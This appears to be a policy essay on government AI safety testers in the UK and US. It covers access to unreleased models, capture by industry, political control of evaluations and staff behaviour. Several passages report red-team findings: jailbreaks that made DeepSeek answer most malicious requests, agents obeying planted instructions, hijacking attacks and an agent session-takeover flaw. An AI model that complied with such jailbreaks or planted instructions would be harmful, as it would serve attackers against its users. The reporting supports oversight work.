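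Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) that an organization is open to control by whoever supplies something it needs. The supplier has more control if the resource is essential, the supplier decides who gets it, and few others can provide it. For government AI safety bodies, unreleased AI models meet all three conditions.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls and publishes the results, as the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes. It can buy a car from a dealer without asking the manufacturer. AI testers can do much the same with a model that is already on sale, but they need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased one, because it exists only on the developer's computers.

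Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister and later minister for AI, told Parliament in a written answer that the UK institute had tested more than 30 models "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan declined to say whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their latest models before release. Outsiders therefore can't normally tell when a company has refused access.

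Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated the UK institute "failing" on its power to correct or stop an AI system, because companies can withdraw access at any time and the institute can't block a release. He rated its accountability "adequate" because it publishes reports and testing tools, but noted that no one is required to tell Parliament when a company withholds a model. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are his own judgments, though the facts behind these two are mostly undisputed.

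Testers also need technical help from developers. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the US center had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. Work like this benefits both sides, but a tester who has to ask the company's engineers whether a strange result is a real danger or a fault in the test has to partly trust their answer.

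Many of the staff come from the companies too. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK institute, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung had worked at OpenAI. In April 2026, the Trump administration removed Collin Burns as director of the US center over his past work at Anthropic.

People also move from government to the companies. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* warned Sunak that some of his policies as prime minister "could be seen as beneficial to a company such as Anthropic". Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role with Anthropic in 2026 and at first planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public research funder. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict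 of interest". Clifford resigned from ARIA, and Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, asked whether the government would review its rules on such moves.

The evidence is mixed on whether regulation suffers when officials leave for private firms. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. A 2015 study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission found mostly the opposite. Those who later left for private law firms tended to win tougher penalties while in government, perhaps to show future employers their skill.

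Some of the ideas behind the tests also came from companies. In September 2023, weeks before either institute existed, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stricter precautions to specific dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents. One expert Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that such announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. The dangers in these policies closely match the institutes' first subjects, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, though governments had worried about both long before AI companies did. AISI also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, which gives each a chance to influence what the other studies.

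### The American agreements

The US institute signed its first access agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. It was to receive their major new models before and after release, research risks with the companies, and suggest safety improvements. Neither company publicly promised to hold back a model that did badly in testing.

The center later renegotiated those agreements to fit Lutnick's mandate. Its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover targeted research as well as testing, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Neither the government nor the companies have published the full terms, so outsiders can't check whether the companies gained anything, such as a say over what the center publishes. On the available evidence, the government asked for the changes to suit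 its own policy.

The government could also pressure the companies. In June 2026 it temporarily banned foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. ITPro also reported that the dispute ended after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access. After such a dispute, a company may find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" test.

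### The dispute over British access

Until the summer of 2026, the UK institute had unusually good access to AI models. The Star reported that when Anthropic announced Mythos that April, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and that it published its findings within six days. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organizations to have had both Mythos and Fable before release, according to the official record, Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

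On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organizations but not to the institute. The Financial Times reported that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described a fear in Britain that only Washington would review the most advanced models.

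Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, replied to Byrne in a letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the United States had the model, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Byrne was already impatient with the institute. On 7 September he complained that his committee had been trying to meet the institute's staff since July and that it had offered a date when members were away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

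The White House's part in this became public after Anthropic and OpenAI released new models on 22 September. Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* quotes a senior American official saying "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

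The official's account could be consistent with the British test of GPT-6 Astra if the US government had reviewed that model first. The stated aim, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. That is reasonable for a model that can find software flaws, but the review gives the White House control over when its ally can start work. The timing was also awkward for Burnham, who was at the United Nations that week promoting the institute as a leader in AI safety.

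On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision after Narayan lobbied privately. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, repeated the report and described the original request as an order, which goes further than most other accounts. The next day Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't list the others. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Narayan told The Indian Express he was confident the tests would continue, but added that "when you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed".

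### Companies or another government

The dispute looks more like dependence on the US government than capture by companies. Politico's sources traced the request to the White House, and the British minister regained access by lobbying in Washington. Anthropic also said, when announcing Mythos 5.1, that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible. In Pfeffer and Salancik's terms, the companies still owned the models, but someone else decided who could use them.

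Anthropic's motives are harder to establish. It kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute three weeks before the White House request became public, and it did not answer ITPro's questions. It was probably following the American policy. A company that wanted to avoid embarrassment would have reason to prefer American testers, who had largely stopped publishing their findings, but Anthropic had given the institute its earlier models, and that September it promised "wide-ranging access" to another outside evaluator.

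Dependence on another government can distort a tester's work even if no company has captured the tester. British ministers might soften a finding about an American model, or a demand for regulation, to avoid another dispute. There was little sign of this in October, when Narayan was preparing a speech arguing that the leading AI companies could not regulate themselves, but the risk remains. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe the institute's early access arrangement as "under threat" because it relies on companies' goodwill. A British law that compelled access might not solve the problem, because the companies keep their most advanced models in the United States and would have to choose between the two governments.

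### Testing the redirection of 2025 for capture

In the UK institute's founding paper, DSIT argued that developers' own safety research has no common standard of quality, so governments should provide publicly accountable evaluations. Critics could challenge this view of the public interest by showing that companies already test their models well and report the results honestly. The table applies DSIT's view to the main changes at the US center, including the later halt in publishing.

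| Change | Who in the industry gains | Evidence that companies caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual rights removed from the mandate, 2025 | Developers, slightly, since the institute had published no tests on the subject | None public |
| Reports on Chinese models, 2025 | American developers that compete with them | OpenAI urged the White House in March 2025 to act against Chinese models |
| Opposition to foreign regulation, 2025 | American developers with customers abroad | Lobbying against European rules since at least 2022 |
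| Halt in publishing assessments, 2026 | Any developer that would have scored badly | None public; White House officials reportedly gave the instruction |

The new tasks on Chinese models and foreign regulation come closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both pressed for a partnership between government and industry on security and federal agencies that could quickly assess any powerful AI system. OpenAI suggested "reimagining" the institute as part of a voluntary partnership overseen by the Commerce Department. Less than three months later, Lutnick gave the center a mandate focused on security and voluntary agreements.

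Biden's October 2024 memorandum had already pointed the institute in much the same direction. In July 2024, eight months before OpenAI wrote to the White House, the Republican Party platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order. Members of Congress were alarmed about DeepSeek without any encouragement from its competitors. OpenAI also wanted relief from state AI laws in return for cooperation, which Lutnick's statement did not provide.

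Capture by investors is more plausible than capture by the companies that build the models. Wei and colleagues report that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would fund political candidates who opposed "misguided regulatory policy". The firm's founders endorsed Trump in 2024, and Sacks, who became his AI adviser, was also a venture capitalist. These investors had the intent and the access to power that Carpenter and Moss look for, and they publicly opposed Biden's approach to AI. However, no public document connects them to the center's new mandate, and Trump may have shared their views before they gave him money.

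The evidence for capture in Britain is weaker. Kyle announced the UK institute's new name alongside an agreement with Anthropic, but a separate unit handled that agreement, and the institute kept testing the company's models. Leaving bias out of the institute's work may have spared developers some criticism, but no public record shows that they asked for the change.

### Where expertise comes from

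Defenders of close ties with companies reply that agencies need expertise, and that most people who understand the newest models have worked for the few companies that build them. Wei and colleagues accept much of this, calling some industry participation both inevitable and desirable. They count it as capture only if it leads to policy that unjustly puts private interests first. A ban on former company staff would have kept Christiano and Irving out of government. Academics are not a fully independent alternative, because many rely on companies for money and computing power.

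This reply is a better justification for hiring from companies than for relying on what they choose to disclose. The Federal Aviation Administration has long let Boeing employees do part of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft, because they know the designs best. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, Congress kept the arrangement in 2020 but gave the agency more control over which employees could do this work and introduced penalties for managers who pressured them. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the plane's flight-control software.

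The US center and the UK institute can't impose such rules on the companies they work with, but they can build more expertise of their own. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical staff in government and independent funding for research. The UK institute has gone further than most, though its tests go out of date quickly. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute spent five months building its hardest cyberattack test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in just over five hours, the first time the institute used the test. Even with its own test, the institute needed OpenAI to give it access to the model without the safeguards that normally stop it from helping with attacks.

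## Neutral competence and responsive competence in technical evaluation

A testing body that hires its own experts depends less on companies, but those experts still work for politicians. Scholars have long disagreed about whether such experts owe politicians neutral or responsive competence. The US center's staff have had to combine the two in their reports on Chinese AI models.

### Kaufman, Heclo and Moe

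Herbert Kaufman, in *Emerging Conflicts in the Doctrines of Public Administration* (1956), described American government as pursuing three values, with the emphasis shifting over time. Early Americans wanted representativeness, so they gave power to legislatures and elected even minor officials. By the late 19th century party bosses were handing out government jobs as rewards, and reformers turned to neutral competence. They introduced entrance examinations and independent commissions, whose members were to follow "explicit, objective standards". But the commissions split authority among so many bodies that nobody could coordinate them, so reformers also came to favour strong presidents and governors. Kaufman expected the alliance between experts and strong executives to break down, because the executives would want to direct the experts and the experts would want to be left alone.

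Hugh Heclo saw that conflict in the president's budget office. In *OMB and the Presidency* (1975), he described how the Nixon administration had placed political appointees above the career staff who examined agencies' spending. Heclo wanted neutral officials to give each president their honest judgment, argue when they thought he was wrong, and then carry out his decision, rather than stand apart from politics. He summed this up as "Speak out, shut up, carry up, carry out". Staff who worked this way could remember what earlier administrations had tried, and Heclo feared that presidents would lose this memory if the staff became identified with any one president.

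Moe argued for responsive competence in 1985 in direct response to Heclo. In his view, the neutrally competent officials Heclo described were useful to the presidency as an institution, but a particular president gains little from advice that would serve his successor equally well.

### The argument for each

Politicians themselves benefit from neutral competence. A president who inherits test results needs to know that his predecessor didn't shape them. Comparisons over time also depend on it. The center's estimate of how far Chinese models trail American ones uses results for models released over several years, and the trend would be unreliable if each administration scored the tests differently. Companies and foreign governments will also share more with testers whose standards they expect to outlast the next election.

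The argument for responsive competence is that expertise can't settle priorities. A network security specialist can explain how to measure a model's hacking skills but has no special authority to decide that hacking matters more than discrimination. If elected leaders don't make that choice, someone voters can't remove will, and may not realize it was a choice. On this view, Lutnick's instruction to study foreign competition and Biden's interest in individual rights are both legitimate.

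The arguments for neutral competence and responsive competence are each strongest for a different part of the work, and they conflict most when a leader's power over priorities starts to affect evaluation results.

### What appointed managers do to performance

Lewis compared appointed and career managers in *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007). George W. Bush's budget office had used a questionnaire to rate about 600 federal programmes from 0 to 100. Half of the score depended on results, and the rest on the programme's purpose, planning and management. Lewis matched each programme's rating to the career history of the official who ran the responsible bureau. Programmes under political appointees scored about five or six points lower than those under career managers, even after he allowed for differences in programme type and setting.

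The appointees had more education and more management experience outside government, but neither was associated with higher scores. Career managers had more experience inside the bureau and stayed longer, and both were associated with higher scores.

Presidents did not assign managers at random, so some of the gap may exist because they sent appointees to programmes that were already in trouble. The budget office that produced the ratings also answered to the president. The true gap is larger than five or six points if that office favoured his appointees, and smaller if it was harder on programmes he disliked and had sent appointees to run.

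George Krause, Lewis and James Douglas used a more objective measure in *Political Appointments, Civil Service Systems, and Bureaucratic Competence* (2006). They compared revenue forecasts made by state executive agencies between 1987 and 2002 with what the states later collected. Politicians often want a particular answer from a forecast, as they do from a model evaluation, but with a forecast the right answer eventually becomes known. In a state that collects $20 billion a year, a forecast that is off by 1% misses by $200 million.

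Krause and colleagues found that forecasts were most accurate in agencies that mixed political and merit selection, such as those with a politically appointed head and staff hired on merit. Agencies that chose both head and staff the same way, whether politically or on merit, did worse. The researchers argued that officials chosen in different ways check one another's mistakes. The finding weakens the simplest case for neutral competence, because adding career officials did not always help. But states rarely change how they select budget staff, so the study mostly compares different states, which may differ in other ways.

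The US center has the mixed form, with a director chosen by political leaders and specialists hired for their skills. Both studies suggest this can work well if the director stays long enough to learn the job.

### Choosing the question and choosing the answer

Suppose a testing office has 1,000 staff hours to spend on a new AI model. A cyber test would take 600 hours and a bias test 700, so the office can't do both. The minister chooses cyber. Some of the staff think bias is more urgent, and they may tell her so, but the choice is hers. The office's report should then say that it didn't test the model for bias, because readers might otherwise assume the model did well.

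Before testing, the staff choose 200 hacking tasks and decide to call a model's ability "high" if it solves at least 40% of them. The model solves 84, or 42%. The minister, who has been promising investors that the model is harmless, objects that 40 of the tasks are unrealistic. The model solved 36 of those 40, so without them it would score 48 out of 160, or 30%, and the office could no longer call its ability "high".

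The minister's objection might be correct, so the staff should consider it. They can ask outside specialists to judge the 40 tasks without knowing which ones the model solved, and then remove any they reject from the scores of every model the office has tested. Suppose the specialists reject ten tasks, of which the model had solved six. The office then publishes the corrected score of 78 out of 190, or 41%. The minister can still allow the model's release, because deciding how much risk to accept is a political choice too, but she would have to defend that decision to a public that can see the corrected score.

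If she had questioned the tasks before the test, nobody could have known whether removing them would raise or lower the score. Setting the method in advance lets leaders influence it without controlling the result.

Disputes often concern choices that fall between neutral and responsive competence, such as which models to compare, which result to put in the headline, and when to publish. A leader can also punish the official responsible for the numbers without changing them, and that official's successor will know about it. In August 2025, Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures, and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged.

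### How the center tested Chinese models

The center's reports on Chinese models began with DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, uses the center's earlier name, CAISI. Staff compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Staff also tried jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards. With one common technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

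In a May report, CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro with a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method treats each AI model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), or one half when ability and difficulty are equal. The staff estimate the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then convert ability to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

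DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times DeepSeek's, so it would solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek has an even chance. The center concluded that DeepSeek trailed the leading American models by about eight months. DeepSeek's own figures had implied a gap of about two months.

This conclusion depends partly on the mix of tasks. DeepSeek came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics benchmarks but was 33 points behind on a test of abstract reasoning. The gap would have been smaller with more mathematics tasks. The center gave equal weight to five subject areas and chose its tasks before seeing the results, which is the precaution the invented office took.

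The staff also tried to evaluate Z.ai's GLM-5.2 fairly. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), they ran the model on their own servers and first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check their setup. For the mathematics tests they used the company's preferred instructions, without which the model scored 5% to 10% lower. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks they tried succeeded.

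| Report | Unfavourable finding | Favourable finding | Test for Chinese Communist Party narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three DeepSeek models, September 2025 | Agents 12 times as likely as American ones to obey planted instructions | Downloads up nearly 1,000% since January | Published |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Behind older American models on cyber and software tasks | The most capable Chinese model when released | Published |
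| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind | Cheaper than a similar American model on five of seven benchmarks | Absent |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models | No public hijacking attack succeeded | Absent |

### Was the selection or the framing political?

The selection was deliberately political, since the White House had publicly told the center to evaluate Chinese models. The White House was entitled to do so under the distinction between questions and answers. But the selection limits what readers can learn, because the center publishes no matching reports on how American models fail. Some testing of American models is done for federal buyers instead. NIST lists an agreement under which the center helps the General Services Administration evaluate AI before federal agencies buy it.

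Critics of the DeepSeek report mostly objected to its framing. Lutnick said that it showed "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) attributed the phrase "adversary AI" to the report, but in NIST's announcement the phrase appears in a quotation from Lutnick. His June 2025 mandate for the center also refers to "adversary" systems, so staff could hardly have avoided the word.

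Eric Hartford, who builds open AI models, accused NIST in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* of turning open science into a security scare, and pointed out that the report contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data. This is a fair reply to anyone who read "security risk" to mean espionage, but it doesn't answer the center's finding that the models are easy to hijack, which can hurt users even if the developer meant no harm. Lutnick had directed the center to look for backdoors, but the announcement did not say whether the center had done so.

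The finding on party narratives also sounded worse in the headline than in the data. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated misleading narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models. So the claim of "four times as many" was accurate, but most of V3.1's answers did not repeat these narratives.

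The dispute over cost gives better evidence about the staff's independence. In 2025 the center found that an OpenAI model, GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes news, objected that the comparison used the developers' prices and ignored that users can run DeepSeek on their own machines. DeepSeek had also cut its prices by more than half in the weeks before the report. Seven months later the center reported that the new DeepSeek model was usually cheaper than its closest American rival. The center listed this among its key findings, though it was awkward for Lutnick, who had presented cost as a sign of American dominance.

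The GLM-5.2 tests favour American companies in one way, even if nobody intended it. The center tested the safeguards of American models with the developers' extra filters switched on, because the public uses them that way. It tested GLM-5.2 without such filters, because someone who downloads the model would run it without them. Both choices are reasonable, but part of the difference in results comes from comparing closed models with a downloadable one, and a reader could mistake it for a difference between American and Chinese models.

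In CAISI's last published test for party narratives, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking gave answers that matched about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. The DeepSeek report of May 2026 has no such test. It came out more than a month before officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing assessments, so the halt can't explain why the test first disappeared. Staff may have run out of time, or run the test and kept the results internal. The White House ordered this test publicly, so if it no longer wants one, it should explain that publicly.

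Judging by the published record, the leaders chose the questions and supplied much of the rhetoric, but the evaluators seem to have tried to answer the questions accurately. Outsiders can verify only part of this. They can download the Chinese models and repeat the public benchmarks, but the center keeps some of its own tests private so that developers can't train models on them.

### Collin Burns

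The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns as the center's director in April 2026 and dropped him within days. Burns was a machine learning researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he was known for studying how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

Accounts differ on how Burns left. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported in the Daily Signal on 23 April that the department had picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through the hiring process. An official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that Burns was asked to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. In his August letter to Lutnick, Khanna wrote that Burns had been "ousted" four days into the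 job. The Post's explanation is the most specific, but the department has not confirmed it.

Officials could have argued from neutrality. The center tests Anthropic's models, and a director who had recently worked there might go easy on former colleagues or, just as damaging, appear to. Federal ethics rules already address this by normally requiring new officials to stay out of specific matters involving a former employer for a year. But the center is small and has few companies to test, so a director who had to avoid Anthropic would miss a large part of the work.

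Officials' actions don't fit that argument well. Burns's employment history was public, so an ordinary conflict check should have caught it before they chose him. He had also worked at OpenAI, whose models the center also tests, and no account mentions that as a problem. In 2025 the White House had given David Sacks ethics waivers that let him work on AI policy while keeping some of his investments.

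Anthropic's quarrel with the administration fits the timing better. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk", as Mitchell noted. But the government was not consistently hostile, since the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model at the same time.

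If the Post's account is right, removing Burns enforced loyalty more than it protected neutrality, though the loyalty was to the administration's side in a dispute with a company, not to a party. Moe would find the decision easy to defend, because a president is entitled to a director he trusts. The choice of Fall, who had already worked for Trump, closely matches what Moe meant by responsive competence. But the remaining staff would soon be testing Anthropic's next model, and they had just seen that a connection to the company could lead to removal. The department could have reduced the pressure on them by publishing a rule on past employment that applied equally to former employees of every developer.

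## Exit, voice and quiet resistance by technical staff

The published tests suggest that the US center's evaluators kept their professional standards under Lutnick's mandate. The tests don't show how many of their colleagues left, or how many stayed but stopped trying. Scholars have studied both reactions, mostly among career officials in much larger agencies.

### Exit, voice, loyalty and neglect

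In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked what people do when an organization they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain in the hope of improving it, which he called voice. Customers mostly use exit, because switching brands is easy, while citizens and party members rely more on voice. Loyalty, or attachment to the organization, makes people slower to leave and more willing to argue.

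Exit can weaken voice because, as Hirschman noticed, the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the organization loses its best critics. But staying does not guarantee influence. Some officials who opposed the Vietnam War stayed in Lyndon Johnson's government. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official dissenters, whose objections were predictable and could be ignored.

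Later researchers added neglect, in which someone stays but lets things get worse. The psychologist Caryl Rusbult and two colleagues described it in 1982 in a study of unhappy romantic relationships, and Dan Farrell applied it to jobs a year later. An AI evaluator who wants her office to test for bias could take another job, argue with her director, keep running cyber tests as carefully as before, or run them carelessly.

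### Quiet resistance and lack of capacity

Quiet resistance means working against a leader's aims without openly refusing, usually through delay, selective effort or leaks. To outsiders, it can look the same as neglect, but a neglectful employee may only be discouraged, while a resister wants the policy to fail.

The public administration scholar Rosemary O'Leary called quiet resistance by government staff "guerrilla government" in *The Ethics of Dissent* (2006). In one of her cases, four Interior Department employees in Nevada worked around their superiors to try to save wetlands that were drying up. They gave information to reporters and environmental groups and helped build support for a law that Congress passed in 1990. O'Leary thought such people could be admirable or dangerous, and she advised managers to welcome open disagreement so that fewer staff would resist in secret. She chose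 striking cases, so they can't show how common guerrilla government is.

Officials who resist often believe they are being loyal to something other than their political leaders. In an interview published by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, a speaker says civil servants have competing loyalties, including to the Constitution, the law, their agency's mission and professional norms. A scientist who leaks a suppressed report may feel she is following her profession's norms.

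A late report is weak evidence of resistance because an office short of staff or computers also misses deadlines, though some patterns help distinguish the two causes.

| Evidence | Lack of capacity | Quiet resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Which work is late | Nearly all of it | Mostly the tasks staff dislike |
| Warnings | Staff ask for help early | Problems appear at the last minute |
| Effect of more money | Work speeds up | Disliked tasks stay slow |

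Even with these patterns, resistance can be hard to tell from inexperience. Specialists may be slow at a new task because they have never done it before, and a new leader's tasks are often both new and unpopular.

### How often staff resist

Golden interviewed career staff at four agencies under Ronald Reagan and sorted what they told her into exit, voice, loyalty and neglect. The agencies were the Civil Rights Division, the Environmental Protection Agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and the Food and Nutrition Service, which ran the food stamp programme. Staff in the last two mostly cooperated, even though Reagan's appointees were withdrawing car safety rules and cutting food aid. The civil rights lawyers argued much more. Golden linked these differences to the staff's political views, profession and confidence, and to the agency's morale and history. Lawyers are trained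 to argue, while the highway agency's engineers were more used to carrying out specifications.

In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), John Brehm and Scott Gates looked for sabotage, meaning work that deliberately undermines a policy. They used surveys of federal employees, records of how social workers spent their time, and observers' notes on police patrols. Most of the people they studied worked hard, and sabotage was rare. Officials' own preferences and the example of their colleagues explained their effort better than supervision did. Surveys probably understate sabotage, since few people admit to it, but the observers who rode with police saw little of it too. Social workers and police officers are also less exposed to a change of president than federal policy staff are.

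Former appointees from Trump's first term, interviewed for the America First Policy Institute's *Tales from the swamp*, accused career staff of withholding information, slow-walking priorities, underperforming on purpose and leaking. The institute supports Trump, and appointees whose policies stalled have reason to blame the staff. Golden's interviewees, who gave a different account, had reason to present themselves as loyal.

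Performance records avoid some of this bias. Spenkuch and colleagues matched personnel and voter records to follow 15,187 contracting officers, who handled more than a million contracts between 2004 and 2019. The same officer's contracts had lower cost overruns under a president of the officer's own party than under other presidents. The difference was about 1% of the contract's initial value, or 6% of the average overrun. An earlier draft put the latter figure at 8%.

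The effect was about the same for Democrats and Republicans. It was clearest in contracts worth at least $25,000, where an officer's effort probably matters more. In smaller contracts, it was too small to distinguish from zero. Spenkuch and colleagues found no sign that managers had given mismatched officers harder work or worse chances of promotion. They also analyzed more than five million responses to a federal staff survey. The survey did not ask about party, so they estimated each respondent's chance of being a Democrat from department, sex and minority status. Respondents more likely to be Democrats reported more effort and a stronger sense of mission under Democratic presidents.

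A drop in morale like this is closer to neglect than to sabotage, and it's compatible with Brehm and Gates, because a workforce can be hardworking and free of saboteurs and still do slightly worse work for a president it dislikes. Wood's monthly records of clean air enforcement are harder to reconcile with either study, since they suggest that EPA staff pushed against Reagan for months. The EPA may have been unusual, or resistance may only appear where staff have a strong common purpose. That purpose is probably weaker among staff who buy services for the government than among those who prosecute polluters.

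### Who leaves after an election

*Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016 working paper; journal article 2021) uses the career records of 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011, excluding political appointees and the Defense Department. About 7.7% of career senior executives, the top grade of the civil service, left in an ordinary year. In a new president's first year, 9.3% left, or roughly 110 more people out of 7,000.

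Elections made little difference to departures below the senior executive level. Staff in the grades just below were slightly less likely to leave in a new president's first year, perhaps because departures above them opened up promotions. Policy disagreement mattered most in the first three years. Bolton and colleagues estimated that about 20% of senior executives would leave over three ordinary years if their agency was a high priority for the president and did not clash with his views. They estimated that about 26% would leave if a new president disagreed with the agency's mission and paid it little attention.

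Bolton and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Spenkuch and colleagues, who found that the share of Democrats among career staff stayed almost level from 1997 to 2019, whoever was president. But Spenkuch and colleagues also found more senior executives leaving as Barack Obama's term ended, in line with Bolton and colleagues. The two studies still differ on why those executives left. Bolton and colleagues measured political disagreement by experts' ratings of whole agencies as liberal or conservative, while Spenkuch and colleagues looked at each person's party. An extra 1.6% of senior executives leaving in one year could easily be too few to change the party balance, especially if some left because a new appointee had stopped consulting them and not because of their own politics.

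Neither data set reaches Trump's second term, when the government began removing some of the job protections that had made staying safe.

### Why experts stay

Most specialists could earn more outside government, so theorists have tried to explain why some stay. Bolton and colleagues assume that officials care about their pay, how close policy is to what they want, and their own influence on it. An official who resigns loses that influence but is still affected by the policy.

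This example uses invented numbers on the same line as the earlier model of an agency, where 0 is pure competitiveness and 1 is pure safety. An evaluator wants policy at 0.8, and a new president wants it at 0.2. If she has half the influence over her office's work, policy ends up at 0.5. Bolton and colleagues measure her dissatisfaction as the square of the distance, which is 0.3² = 0.09. If she resigns, policy moves to 0.2 and her dissatisfaction rises to 0.6² = 0.36. Staying lowers her dissatisfaction by 0.27, so she stays if higher pay elsewhere is worth 0.1 to her on the same scale.

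Now suppose the president's appointees stop listening to her. Policy is at 0.2 whether she stays or goes, so she leaves for the better pay. In this version, she leaves only once she loses her influence, even though she already disagreed with the policy. A person who can't bear to take part in a policy she opposes might leave earlier. The example also can't explain why she joined under a friendly president, when policy would have been close to 0.8 without her, so pride in the work would have to explain that.

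*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) explains how officials become experts. Its model has "zealots", who care about policy, and "slackers", who care only about material rewards. The legislature can't tell them apart. It decides how much freedom to give an official, who then decides whether to spend effort on learning the job and whether to stay for a second period. The legislature benefits from expertise because an expert knows how circumstances will affect a policy before choosing it. But much of what an official learns, such as an agency's records and procedures, is worth little to other employers, so she risks making the effort and then losing either her job or her influence over policy.

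Secure tenure reduces this risk, and officials who become experts are rewarded with freedom over policy. Only zealots value that freedom, so only they become experts and stay. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides on Gailmard and Patty's later book describe this as "compensating" civil servants with discretion, because government can't match private pay. The legislature would prefer expert slackers, who would carry out its wishes without adding their own, but slackers in the model have no incentive to become experts. Gailmard and Patty conclude that neutral competence conflicts with officials' incentives. The record of the center's evaluators doesn't support a claim that strong, since people with firm views about AI can still score a test honestly.

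If a new leader takes away experts' discretion after they have made the effort to build their skills, they have less reason to stay. Recruits who see this happen have less reason to develop skills that only the government needs. The damage to recruitment could outlast the leader.

### AI evaluators

Gailmard and Patty's theory fits AI evaluators only in part, because it is limited to skills that lose at least some of their value outside government, and much of an evaluator's skill keeps its value. An AI company will pay a great deal for someone who can measure whether a model helps a novice make a weapon. Evaluators therefore have good reason to learn the work whatever the government does, and the harder problem is keeping them. If they left, they would lose the trust of other agencies and the use of what they know from classified evidence.

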